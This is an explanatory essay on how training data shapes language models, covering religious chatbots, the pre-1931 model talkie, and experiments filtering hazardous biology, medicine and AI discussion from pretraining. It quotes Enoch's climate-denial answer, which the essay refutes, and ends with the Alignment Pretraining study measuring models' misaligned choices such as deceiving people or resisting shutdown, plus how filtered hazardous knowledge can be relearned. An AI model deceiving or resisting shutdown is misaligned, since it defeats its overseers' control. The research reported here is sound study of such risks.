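Gloo sells Christian models, and its own staff wrote the benchmark. The press release reports that these models beat others by more than 30 points on faith. They would be expected to score well, since Gloo trains them to give biblically grounded answers and the benchmark awards points for biblical grounding. It would be more informative to compare them with a general model instructed to answer as a Christian. TrueCatholic AI's *Unapologetically Catholic* describes a set of Catholic instructions that works as a system prompt on any model. In the company's own tests, these instructions raised Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, from an F to an A. TrueCatholic AI also has an interest in its result, but the result is consistent with the paper's finding that general models can produce more Christian teaching than they include by default.

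### What lies underneath

A builder can therefore make a Christian chatbot by steering a general model instead of training a new one. The table compares Enoch with seven religious systems. BibleAI comes from Rhema, which runs a Bible study app. *Paterikon-3B* specialises in Orthodox theology, and *North Air 1* is a very small model with a Christian outlook. Longbeard makes Magisterium AI, its current chatbot, and Ephrem, a model it has not yet released. Hyder.ai serves Shia Muslims. Fine-tuning here means further training on examples of the desired answers.

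| System | Method | General model underneath |
|---|---|---|
| North Air 1 | Training from scratch | None |
| Ephrem | Training from scratch | None |
| Paterikon-3B | Continued pretraining | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, from Alibaba |
| BibleAI | Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning | Gemma 4 E4B, from Google |
| Enoch | Fine-tuning | Mistral Nemo 12B, from Mistral |
| Gloo's models | Fine-tuning and retrieval | Not disclosed |
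| Magisterium AI | Retrieval | An open model its founder calls "OSS" |
| Hyder.ai | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

BibleAI shows how much a small amount of late training can shape a model's character. Rhema gave Gemma further next-word training on Christian texts, then examples of good answers, and finally fewer than a thousand pairs of answers that people had ranked. According to Rhema's *Meet BibleAI*, the ranked pairs shaped the model's behavior in conversation more than any other stage. BibleAI now declines to help with résumés. Gemma can write them, so BibleAI probably still can too, and it probably retains most of what Gemma learned about other religions and about nonbelief.

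Rhema also admits that BibleAI sometimes leans towards Reformed (Calvinist) readings where it should present several traditions. Choosing Christian texts did not settle which Christian traditions the model's answers would reflect. Rhema runs its own app on closed general models because they still give better results.

A builder who starts from a general model also inherits another company's choices about training text. An Orthodox believer who uses Paterikon-3B gets a model trained on the Church Fathers on top of a corpus that the Chinese company Alibaba selected. In *Our AI Models*, Gloo promises "no unfiltered general web data in training" but names no base model. If Gloo started from someone else's model, the promise can cover only its own training.

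Magisterium AI searches a library of documents to answer users' questions. Longbeard's founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, describes the library's history in *What is Catholic AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. It began with about 600 documents, such as the Catechism and the Code of Canon Law. Users soon wanted advice about their own lives, which these texts did not supply directly. Longbeard added homilies and addresses in which popes had applied doctrine to everyday problems, and the library grew to more than 28,000 documents.

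The "OSS" model that writes the answers is probably GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Press reports have not clearly distinguished the library from the training text. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) described 27,000 Church documents as the language model's only sources, and ThePrint reported in 2026 that Longbeard had trained the tool on more than 32,000 doctrines and teachings. According to Sanders, the documents guide a model that had already been trained on much other text.

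Sanders tried fine-tuning but gave it up because the results were unreliable on unusual questions. The builder of *scholastic llm dpo v3*, a Catholic fine-tune of another Alibaba model, likewise warns that the model can invent citations and misrepresent the Catechism. Sanders also worries that a general model will follow Church teaching 99 percent of the time and then contradict it. He concluded that Longbeard had to train its own model.

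Hyder.ai's founder, Raza Merchant, had a different reason for building a separate system. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) quotes him as saying that general chatbots had information about Islam but often lacked the context to answer a Shia Muslim accurately. Hyder.ai draws on Shia sources and scholarship, and aims to tell users where scholars disagree instead of presenting one ruling as binding on everyone. Merchant does not say in the article whether he trained a model or connected an existing one to a library, so it is unclear how much other material the system contains.

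### How much text a community has

Of these methods, only training from scratch can keep unwanted text out of a model altogether, and it takes far more text than most communities have. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 tokens of training text for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. North Air 1 has 124 million parameters, as many as the smallest version of GPT-2 in 2019. It would therefore need about 2.5 billion tokens, whereas an English Bible has roughly 1 million.

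Paterikon-3B's corpus of Church Fathers, saints' lives and theology contains 116 million tokens. Even repeated four times, the corpus would be enough to train a model with only about 23 million parameters, less than a fifth of North Air 1's size.

North Air 1 is a small model that can work with only 512 tokens at a time, roughly 380 words, including the user's question and its own answer. The Sermon on the Mount is over 2,000 words long, so a user could not paste it in and ask about it. BibleAI, which runs on a large company's model, can take in 128,000 tokens, about half the length of the New Testament or more. North Air 1's limit probably has more to do with computing costs than with a shortage of Christian text, but groups that train from scratch usually face both problems.

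North Air 1's developers publish no test scores, so the loss of accuracy is unknown. They also do not say what text they trained the model on, but they promise answers on science, mathematics and code, which suggests that the text included more than Christian writing.

Longbeard did not have enough Catholic text for the second version of Ephrem, which has 3 billion parameters and by the same rule would need 60 billion tokens. If the 28,000 documents in Longbeard's library averaged 100,000 tokens, about the length of a book, they would supply 2.8 billion tokens, less than 5 percent of the amount needed. Longbeard had to add outside datasets before the model could reason or understand languages such as Korean. The company then used post-training to try to make the model answer only from its Catholic knowledge, which Sanders calls "a messy process".

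Sanders reports that this version did 50 percent better than its nearest competitor on Longbeard's own test of faithfulness to Church teaching. According to ThePrint, Ephrem will launch in 2027. Even a successful model that one faith trained from scratch will have learned many of its abilities from other people's text.

### Enoch and the claim to be "trained on reality"

Adams announced a natural-health chatbot in late 2023 and promised it by the end of March 2024. He planned to use millions of documents by more than 1,000 authors. The surgeon David Gorski predicted in *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (Respectful Insolence, 2023) that the chatbot would repeat the misinformation on Adams's websites, and he doubted that millions of documents were enough to build one. Adams adapted an existing model, which takes less data than building one from scratch. The chatbot, Enoch, launched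 in July 2025 after about 20 months of work and cost less than $2 million, according to posts by Brighteon, Adams's media platform.

A second version followed that October (Brighteon, 2025). Its best documentation is the model card *CWC Mistral Nemo 12B V2 q4 k m*, from the Consumer Wellness Center, a non-profit whose model development Adams led. The card does not use the name Enoch, but *Mistral Nemo 12B CWC Enoch 251014 GGUF*, a page where etemiz shares a copy of the model, links the model to that name. The model is based on Mistral Nemo, a general model from the French company Mistral.

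Consumer Wellness Center says an algorithm selected the training text, which comprises more than 100 million pages of science papers, books, articles and transcripts. It does not publish a list of sources or the algorithm's criteria. Its stated aim was to overcome the "pro-pharma bias" of nearly all base models. By this account, the base model, Mistral Nemo, had already learned the mainstream view of medicine, and Enoch probably retains much of that view.

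Brighteon advertised Enoch as the only AI engine "trained on reality" and offered an answer about climate change as an example. The prompt was to explain why climate change is "a junk science hoax". The answer affirmed this and gave nine reasons, including that temperatures had not risen for two decades, that the sun was a likelier cause of warming than carbon dioxide, and that the people behind the hoax wanted to reduce the world's population.

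Measurements contradict the main scientific claims in Enoch's answer. The ten years from 2015 to 2024 were the warmest on record. The sun's output has not increased since the 1980s, while the Earth's surface has warmed quickly. The upper atmosphere has cooled in that time, as scientists expect when greenhouse gases cause the warming; a brighter sun would have warmed it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews this research, concluded in 2021 that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. Enoch's answer also contradicts itself, because it denies recent warming in one point and attributes it to natural causes in the next.

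The prompt already included the claim that climate change is a hoax, so the answer does not show how Enoch would respond to a neutral question. Another of Brighteon's examples suggests that false premises in a prompt easily carry over into Enoch's answers. The prompt was a question about how the "deep state" had tried to destroy Michael Flynn, Donald Trump's former national security adviser, "under Joe Biden", and Enoch's answer placed the whole affair in Biden's presidency. Prosecutors charged Flynn in 2017 and Trump pardoned him in November 2020, two months before Biden took office.

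Small models often give answers that match whatever the user assumes. Testing the original Mistral Nemo on the same prompts would show how much of Enoch's answers came from Adams's training and how much from this tendency.

### Whether a like-minded chatbot hides its users' errors

Some Christians object to chatbots designed to share their users' beliefs. In Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, Dennis Petri, who directs an institute for religious freedom, describes turning down an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot. Petri holds some conservative views and grants that mainstream models reflect mainstream data. But he wants tools that help him find out when he is wrong, and he thinks a chatbot tuned to his side would make that harder. He criticizes Gloo for the same reason, writing that its chatbot adjusts its spiritual answers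 to what the user already believes.

A reply suggested by the work on secular defaults is that general chatbots already do this for secular users. Someone who thinks of forgiveness as a way to feel better gets advice based on that view and may never come across the idea that forgiving is a duty. Wingate and colleagues make the related argument that secularism is not necessarily neutral.

This reply is fair, but it does not answer Petri. If general chatbots flatter secular users, giving Christians a chatbot that flatters them leaves both groups hearing too little disagreement, and each would probably learn more from the other's chatbot.

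The harm this does depends on what the community's texts are about. The Catechism is the right authority on what the Catholic Church teaches, and a user who doubts Magisterium AI's account of a doctrine can look it up there. Natural-health articles are not a reliable authority on whether a treatment works or whether the planet is warming. A model trained to agree with them will repeat their mistakes, mostly to people who already believe the articles and have little reason to check.

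## A model trained only on text from before 1931

Most of the religious and natural-health chatbots run on models that had already learned the views their builders distrust. The language model talkie shows what happens when builders leave out a whole outlook from the start. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes training it from scratch on English text from before 1931. Its builders selected text by date, not belief, so this is not worldview-driven filtering. But the cutoff excludes everything written later about the Second World War, the civil rights movement and the computer. Outsiders can also check whether an answer contains knowledge from after the cutoff.

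### The model and its twin

Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. This ratio matches the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States.

They also trained a twin on FineWeb, a modern web corpus, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The two models' training texts differ in medium as well as date, because talkie learned from scanned print and the twin from web pages.

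Forecasters had already built models with date limits so that they could test prediction methods fairly on past events. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) points out that a model that links "Enron" with "bankrupt" cannot fairly test a method for predicting the company's collapse. Telling a modern model to ignore later events does not solve this, because models cannot reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026).

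Other teams have built historical models. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes much smaller Polish models trained on text from 1800 to 1918.

### Knowledge, language, arithmetic and code

On standard tests, talkie came close to its twin in language understanding and arithmetic but did worse on knowledge. Excluding questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the knowledge gap. Levine and colleagues suspect the rest comes from badly scanned text and the different mix of subjects.

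Scanning can do a lot of damage because the software that turns images of old pages into text often misreads them. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Kocur tried to correct 20 scanned passages by hand. Eleven had few errors, but the other nine were beyond repair, for instance because the software had mixed the lines of two columns. Training another twin on modern text with similar damage would show how much of talkie's deficit comes from scanning.

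Modern wording also puts models trained on old text at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed questions on modern topics, then had Claude rewrite some of the rest in old-fashioned prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model from Alibaba, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent, while talkie's hardly changed, going from 51.2 to 52.3 percent. The modern model's lead shrank from 15 points to less than 2, although the rewritten set was smaller, so the scores before and after are not exactly comparable.

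The model talkie does better than its twin on questions taken from old texts. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions for *Chronologic*, based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. They checked how often each model gave the authentic answer a higher probability than any of several alternatives.

| Task | talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Matching a passage to its social setting | 24.9% | 13.6% |
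| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

Some of the wrong answers were in modern style, so part of talkie's lead probably reflects familiarity with old prose. When models had to write their own answers, the best general models were far ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96 on knowledge and inference, against 23 for the chat version of talkie. A much more capable model trained on modern text can therefore imitate the past better than one limited to old text. The imitations still tend towards caricature, with too many "thees" and "thous" and overly pious women.

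Levine and colleagues also tested programming in Python, although talkie's training texts predate digital computers. They showed pairs of old-text and modern models a few Python functions and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem. The old-text models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, and their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie received a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

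### Surprise at later events

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and researchers call improbable text surprising. They divide by length so that they can compare long and short texts:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

In plain English text, a byte is one character. At a surprise of 1 bit per byte, each additional character halves the probability of the text on average.

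Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Average surprise by decade rose after the 1930 cutoff, most sharply for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Descriptions of recent events might be harder for any model to predict, so Luo and colleagues included a modern model in a similar test. They used 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines covering 1700 to 2025. Talkie's base model averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones, a difference that makes a 50-character text about 10 million times less probable. Meta's Llama 3.1 showed no such rise around 1930. *DatedGPT* (2026), using a closely related measure, also found a rise after the cutoff in models with recent cutoffs.

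A model's surprise can be high just because a text contains unfamiliar names or words, so high surprise does not mean that the model judges an event unlikely. Kocur put older and newer words into the same sentences, and the largest Polish model's surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for the newer words. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. These results are good evidence that later text is mostly missing from the training data, but they don't help much in judging whether a model could have foreseen later events.

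### Answers about the future and social life

Talkie's explicit predictions are inconsistent. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* reports that when asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it also warned of tensions in Europe. Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* describes another user's test in which talkie predicted a world war in 1936 and the end of sunshine by 1999.

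Talkie predicted that in 2026 steamships would link London and New York in ten days, although ocean liners were already crossing the Atlantic in under five days by 1930. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, asked it 100 times what year it was. The median answer was around 1860, according to Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*. In one answer, talkie named James Buchanan as president and predicted that Abraham Lincoln would succeed him. Breen thinks that post-training on Victorian etiquette manuals biases the chat version towards that period. When he asked talkie about its age, home and profession, its answers mostly described men, a surprising number of them in London.

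Its social advice can be equally dated. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) includes the model's advice that a man visiting a lady should send up his card and call no more than once a fortnight in winter. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its sources and can offend users, but they report no systematic test of its output on race, women or empire. Kocur's models reproduce antisemitic statements from their period.

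People before 1931 argued for and against votes for women, colonial rule and the prohibition of alcohol. The date cutoff allowed text from both sides to enter the corpus, whereas a filter for belief would remove one side.

Talkie also makes many mistakes about its own period. In Gizmodo's *Talkie Is a 'Vintage LLM' Trained on Pre-1930 Data*, a writer who follows cricket found that talkie described an 1882 match that never took place. Its account of the famous real match that year included wrong scores and an invented player.

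### How later facts got in

A date limit is hard to enforce because library catalogues contain wrong dates and publishers add introductions and footnotes to old books. The Decoder gives the example of a 1925 book whose 1960 edition has an updated preface.

Levine and colleagues built a classifier that scored whole documents by looking for short word sequences typical of later writing, and used it to filter them. A modern footnote in a long old book may barely affect the score. Some later text got through, and the 13-billion-parameter model can give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Their report also includes an answer that names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and lists three of his laws, two of them with the wrong year. In a caption, they attribute this answer to the final model, but in the text they attribute the information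 about Roosevelt to an earlier version with 7 billion parameters.

Luo and colleagues tested leakage by asking models to explain 1,744 events and give the year of each. Their strict rule required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while their relaxed rule required only one correct detail. The table gives results for the chat versions, using the strict rule for events before each model's cutoff and the relaxed rule for later ones.

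| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Earlier events recalled | Later events with a correct detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (larger instruction set) | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% |

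Talkie gave a correct detail for about 9 of the 1,025 later events, and some of those may have been guesses. But the test can miss leakage. Talkie recalled only about a third of the events before its cutoff, even though its corpus probably covers them far more fully than anything later. It could therefore have been trained on many stray later passages and still not recall the events they describe. TimeCapsuleLLM's score of zero is even weaker evidence against leakage, because that model could not recall earlier events either.

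Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to their likely sources. The model gave 1918 as the founding year of Czechoslovakia, and an earlier version could explain the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The corpus contained relevant passages from a series on mineral resources that began in 1882 and from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The library catalogue may list only the first volume's year for such series, in which case a date filter lets every later volume through.

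Kocur gives the most detailed account of a search for leaks. The Polish collection held 298,102 documents, and Kocur searched them for words such as "hitler" and "gestapo", for modern copyright notices and for later dates. Several words that looked modern were older. "Stalin", for example, appeared as a surname in the press in 1914. Some later dates weren't leaks either. For example, 1968 was the final repayment year of a loan made in 1908, and the scanning software had misread a 1289 as 1989.

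Kocur removed 3,733 documents, including 418 duplicates. Before this, 331 documents contained "hitler", and afterwards none did. Thirteen of the removed documents were scans from a lending collection that holds modern editions, and the catalogue's date field had flagged none of them.

Kocur later found leaks that the search had missed. One library classified works by the era of the original, so recent translations of old books had ended up in the corpus. At least 90 documents from that library were certainly from after 1930, including volumes of Proust translated in the late 1930s. They made up 0.04 percent of the corpus, and counting every doubtful case from the library would raise the figure to 0.38 percent. Neither figure includes later text from other sources that contains no modern words or dates.

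Modern AI systems transcribe old pages more accurately than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts, which is another way such facts can leak into the training data.

### Modern models in post-training

Levine and colleagues first trained talkie to converse using examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained it towards the ones Claude preferred. The average rating Claude gave talkie for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

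A judge can change a model without writing any of its text, because training reinforces the answers the judge scores highly. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version of talkie answered in the list format common among modern chatbots. A judge might also reward correct answers about events after the cutoff, which would strengthen leaked knowledge. In tests by Luo and colleagues, talkie's base model gave a correct detail for 0.3 percent of these later events, and the chat version did so for 0.9 percent. But recall of earlier events rose from 2.9 to 34.5 percent, so the chat version may simply be better at answering questions.

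Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of TypewriterLM's answers. Every word in a training answer had to come from an old source passage, except for a short list of function words such as "the". Claude wrote the first 1,000 questions to fit these answers, and people checked them. TypewriterLM then learned to write questions and produced most of a larger set of 287,860 question-answer pairs, though a modern model still filtered them.

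The two chat versions of TypewriterLM beat GPT-1900 in 46.5 and 42.0 percent of cases in a comparison judged by GPT-4o mini. GPT-1900 is less than half the size of TypewriterLM, but it learned from answers that modern models wrote freely. Strictly limiting the language of the answers TypewriterLM learned from therefore probably made it less helpful than it could have been.

### From dates to beliefs

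Talkie's results suggest that a model can still learn language and arithmetic well when a whole outlook is left out of its training data, if enough other text remains. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, far more than any of the religious communities described earlier could supply from their own writings.

The missing knowledge also does not reliably make talkie's answers cautious. Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, asked it whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic, and it answered, "I think not." Claude Shannon established that link in the late 1930s, and it underlies digital computers. A model trained without one side of a religious or political argument might dismiss that side's ideas in the same way.

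Filtering by belief would be harder to check than filtering by date. Anyone can test talkie's cutoff by asking about events in 1936, but people disagree about whether a history of atheism promotes atheism. Luo and colleagues note that even in a model with a date limit, leaked social values are hard to detect, because someone has to draw them out of the model and judge them.

A belief is also harder to remove from a corpus than later events are. Nobody before 1931 described the United Nations, so a pre-1931 corpus contains nothing about it if every document is dated correctly. But other people quote, mock and rebut those who hold a belief, so a filter that removes only the believers' own writing leaves much of the belief in the corpus, mostly in their opponents' words.

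## Experiments that remove one subject from the training text

A date cutoff removes thousands of subjects at once, so talkie's mistakes cannot show what any single omission does to a model. Four recent studies each removed one subject and left most of the corpus intact. The subjects were biology that might help someone make a weapon, weapons of mass destruction in general, medicine, and AI. These studies provide the best measurements of a targeted filter's side effects and of how well its intended effect lasts.

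### Matched models

Each team compared matched models, trained alike except for the text under study. Filtering shrinks the corpus, so a team has to replace the removed text or the filtered model will get less training. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text. In the later part of training, they also added documents that their word list had flagged but their classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science about the same. *Alignment Pretraining* repeated randomly chosen documents, so only 453.5 billion of its 500 billion tokens of filtered web text were unique. Any difference between matched models therefore reflects the replacement text as well as the removed text.

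Scores also vary by chance between models trained on the same text from different random starting points, so a difference of a point or two between single models means little. Training several copies of each model would show how much scores vary, but one model in *Alignment Pretraining* cost about $35,000, and the team could not afford repeats.

### Removing hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. After release, the developer cannot recall the model or monitor its use. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web pages, followed by 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and practice questions.

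The word list had 6,178 terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on the hazardous subject. It flagged 8.42 percent of the web pages. A classifier then rechecked these pages and flagged only those it rated more likely than not to be hazardous, which left 0.94 percent of the corpus flagged. Most of what the word list removed was therefore probably harmless.

For the main experiments, the researchers set the classifier's threshold much lower to avoid missing anything. At that setting, the filter removed a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about making software harder to copy.

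To check for the removed knowledge, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test whose questions stand in for more dangerous ones. A model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 percent by chance, so they dropped the 32 percent of questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that presented each option separately and counted the one the model rated most probable as its answer.

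| Filter | Web pages removed | Later documents removed | Hazardous subject, multiple choice | Hazardous subject, harder version | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Word list throughout | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier in the later part | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance on the harder version, but on the multiple-choice version they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, perhaps because they had learned how such questions work. General ability hardly changed. The higher average in the last row comes almost entirely from a test in which the model guesses the final word of a passage. That gain is probably noise, because the paper gives the unfiltered model's score on the test as 47 percent in one place and 52 percent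 in another.

These results suggest that a corpus of this size contains enough repetition that a filter can remove a lot of text it was not meant to remove without doing much harm to the model. But the general tests cover school subjects and everyday reasoning, so they would barely detect that a model had learned less about how the pandemic affected trade or sport. The filter's mistakes were concentrated in text about such effects.

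Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. They filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model's score on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They call this a 33 percent reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance:

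reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. However, the unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above chance, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold after trying several, so the result may look slightly better than it would in a fresh test.

Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on sample documents written by AI. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harmful content. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to recheck what a smaller classifier had flagged. This was their least successful filter, and the model trained on the resulting corpus scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the samples.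 A developer who tests a filter only on invented examples may therefore be badly wrong about how it affects a model.

### Removing medicine token by token

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping related subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens.

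One page in the training data describes growing vegetables in water instead of soil and mentions in passing that sterile conditions reduce the risk of food poisoning. A document filter must either discard the whole page or keep the medical phrase. A token filter can remove only the phrase, so it loses less non-medical text for the same amount of medical text removed.

During pretraining, a model predicts each token, and the training program adjusts the model to make the correct token more probable. In the milder version of their method, Rathi and Radford switched off this adjustment for medical tokens, so the model still used them as context but was not trained to predict them. In the stricter version, they also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model did not receive the original token even as context.

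To avoid labelling millions of tokens by hand, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects. They found 600 medical features and labelled tokens as medical if they strongly activated at least two of them, along with some neighbouring tokens. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the whole corpus.

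To compare the side effects of filtering tokens and filtering whole documents, researchers trained models with 521 million parameters, removing 3 to 50 percent of the tokens. When a token-filtered and a document-filtered model were equally bad at predicting medical papers, the token-filtered model was better at predicting biology papers.

Their most striking figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest model under the stricter method. It compares two amounts of computation:

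slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

A slowdown of 7,000 means the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. If developers increase parameters and training text in equal proportion, computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 21 million. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30, which made the model about as good as an unfiltered one with roughly 330 million parameters.

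The 7,000-fold figure is less certain than it looks because it appears to extend a trend line beyond the fully trained models. By the same arithmetic, the smallest unfiltered model in the study used only about 900 times less computation than the largest. The figure also does not mean that restoring the knowledge would take 7,000 times as much work.

Other tests point in the same direction. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects far from medicine and a slight loss in biology for the token-filtered ones. When they answered health questions in their own words, token filtering made correct answers at least 10 times rarer. (The paper's text gives a factor of 10 and a caption gives up to 20.)

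The effect depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, though this somewhat weakened the model on other subjects. The slowdown grew with model size, but their largest model was small by commercial standards. They warn that a much larger model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

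### How quickly the knowledge returns

Post-training can suppress a model's knowledge without removing it, so slow relearning is better evidence than a low test score that the model lacks the knowledge. Suppressed knowledge tends to return after very little further training, whereas a model that never had the knowledge must learn it from the new text.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. They then trained both sets of models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the hazardous biology. This quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. The articles could not have taught the models this biology, so the models with circuit breaking must have retained it.

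To simulate an attack, the researchers trained the models on 24,453 papers about the hazardous subject. The filtered models remained resistant after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, while safeguards developed by others had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The attack took 17 hours on two processors, so the computing required would not stop a determined attacker, but the difficulty of finding suitable text might. Compiling the papers and the accompanying tests had cost more than $200,000.

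Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a filtered model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. They compared filtering with unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a subject from a finished model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with the stricter token filter needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model, and the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much. For every method, larger models needed less text relative to the size of their original training.

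Glarou and Jaggi, who built the medical filter described earlier, found that much less text was enough. Their largest filtered model, with about 1 billion parameters, caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of one book. They also tested a method that pushes a model away from medical text during pretraining, which raised the requirement to about 2 million tokens.

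The gap between 100,000 and 300 million tokens probably comes largely from what each team measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which depends on vocabulary and style as well as facts. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to specialist questions, and a model can learn the style of a medical paper long before it can answer such questions. The smaller unfiltered model had also learned less, so its filtered counterpart had less to learn to match it. Claims that a filter resists relearning should therefore state which test was used.

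The filtered models could still use the missing biology when someone put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a summary of a relevant scientific paper. Adding circuit breaking largely stopped the models from using the summaries, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied text together. A company that runs its own model could make use of this weakness by giving trusted users access to a database of the excluded material and withholding it from everyone else.

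### Adding and removing text about AI

The first three studies removed technical knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* concerns how a model expects an AI to behave, which is closer to an outlook. Researchers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving people or resisting shutdown. The web has many stories and warnings about misaligned AIs, and a model that learns from this text might imitate those AIs when told that it is an AI.

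The team trained models the same size as those in the biology study. It filtered most discussion of AI out of one model's training text. For other models, it added AI-written documents, equal to about 1 percent of the training text, in which an AI facing a difficult choice behaves well or badly. It then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The added documents covered scenarios the team had based on articles, but not the 1,503 it had based on a textbook.

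The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns give results after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Article scenarios, base model | Textbook scenarios, base model | Article scenarios, after post-training | Textbook scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
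| AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| AI text removed, good examples added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios that the documents did not cover. Filtering made little further difference once the good examples were in. After post-training, it lowered the misalignment rate by only about 1 to 2 points. When the team added good examples only in the last 1 percent of base-model training, the filtered model was slightly worse than the unfiltered one, with a misalignment rate of 12.4 percent against 9.4 percent on the article scenarios.

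The benefit of filtering alone is also uncertain. The team presented every scenario with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50 percent. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its place in the order, which would push its score towards 50 percent regardless of its attitude to AI. This tendency may therefore explain some of the gap between the first two rows.

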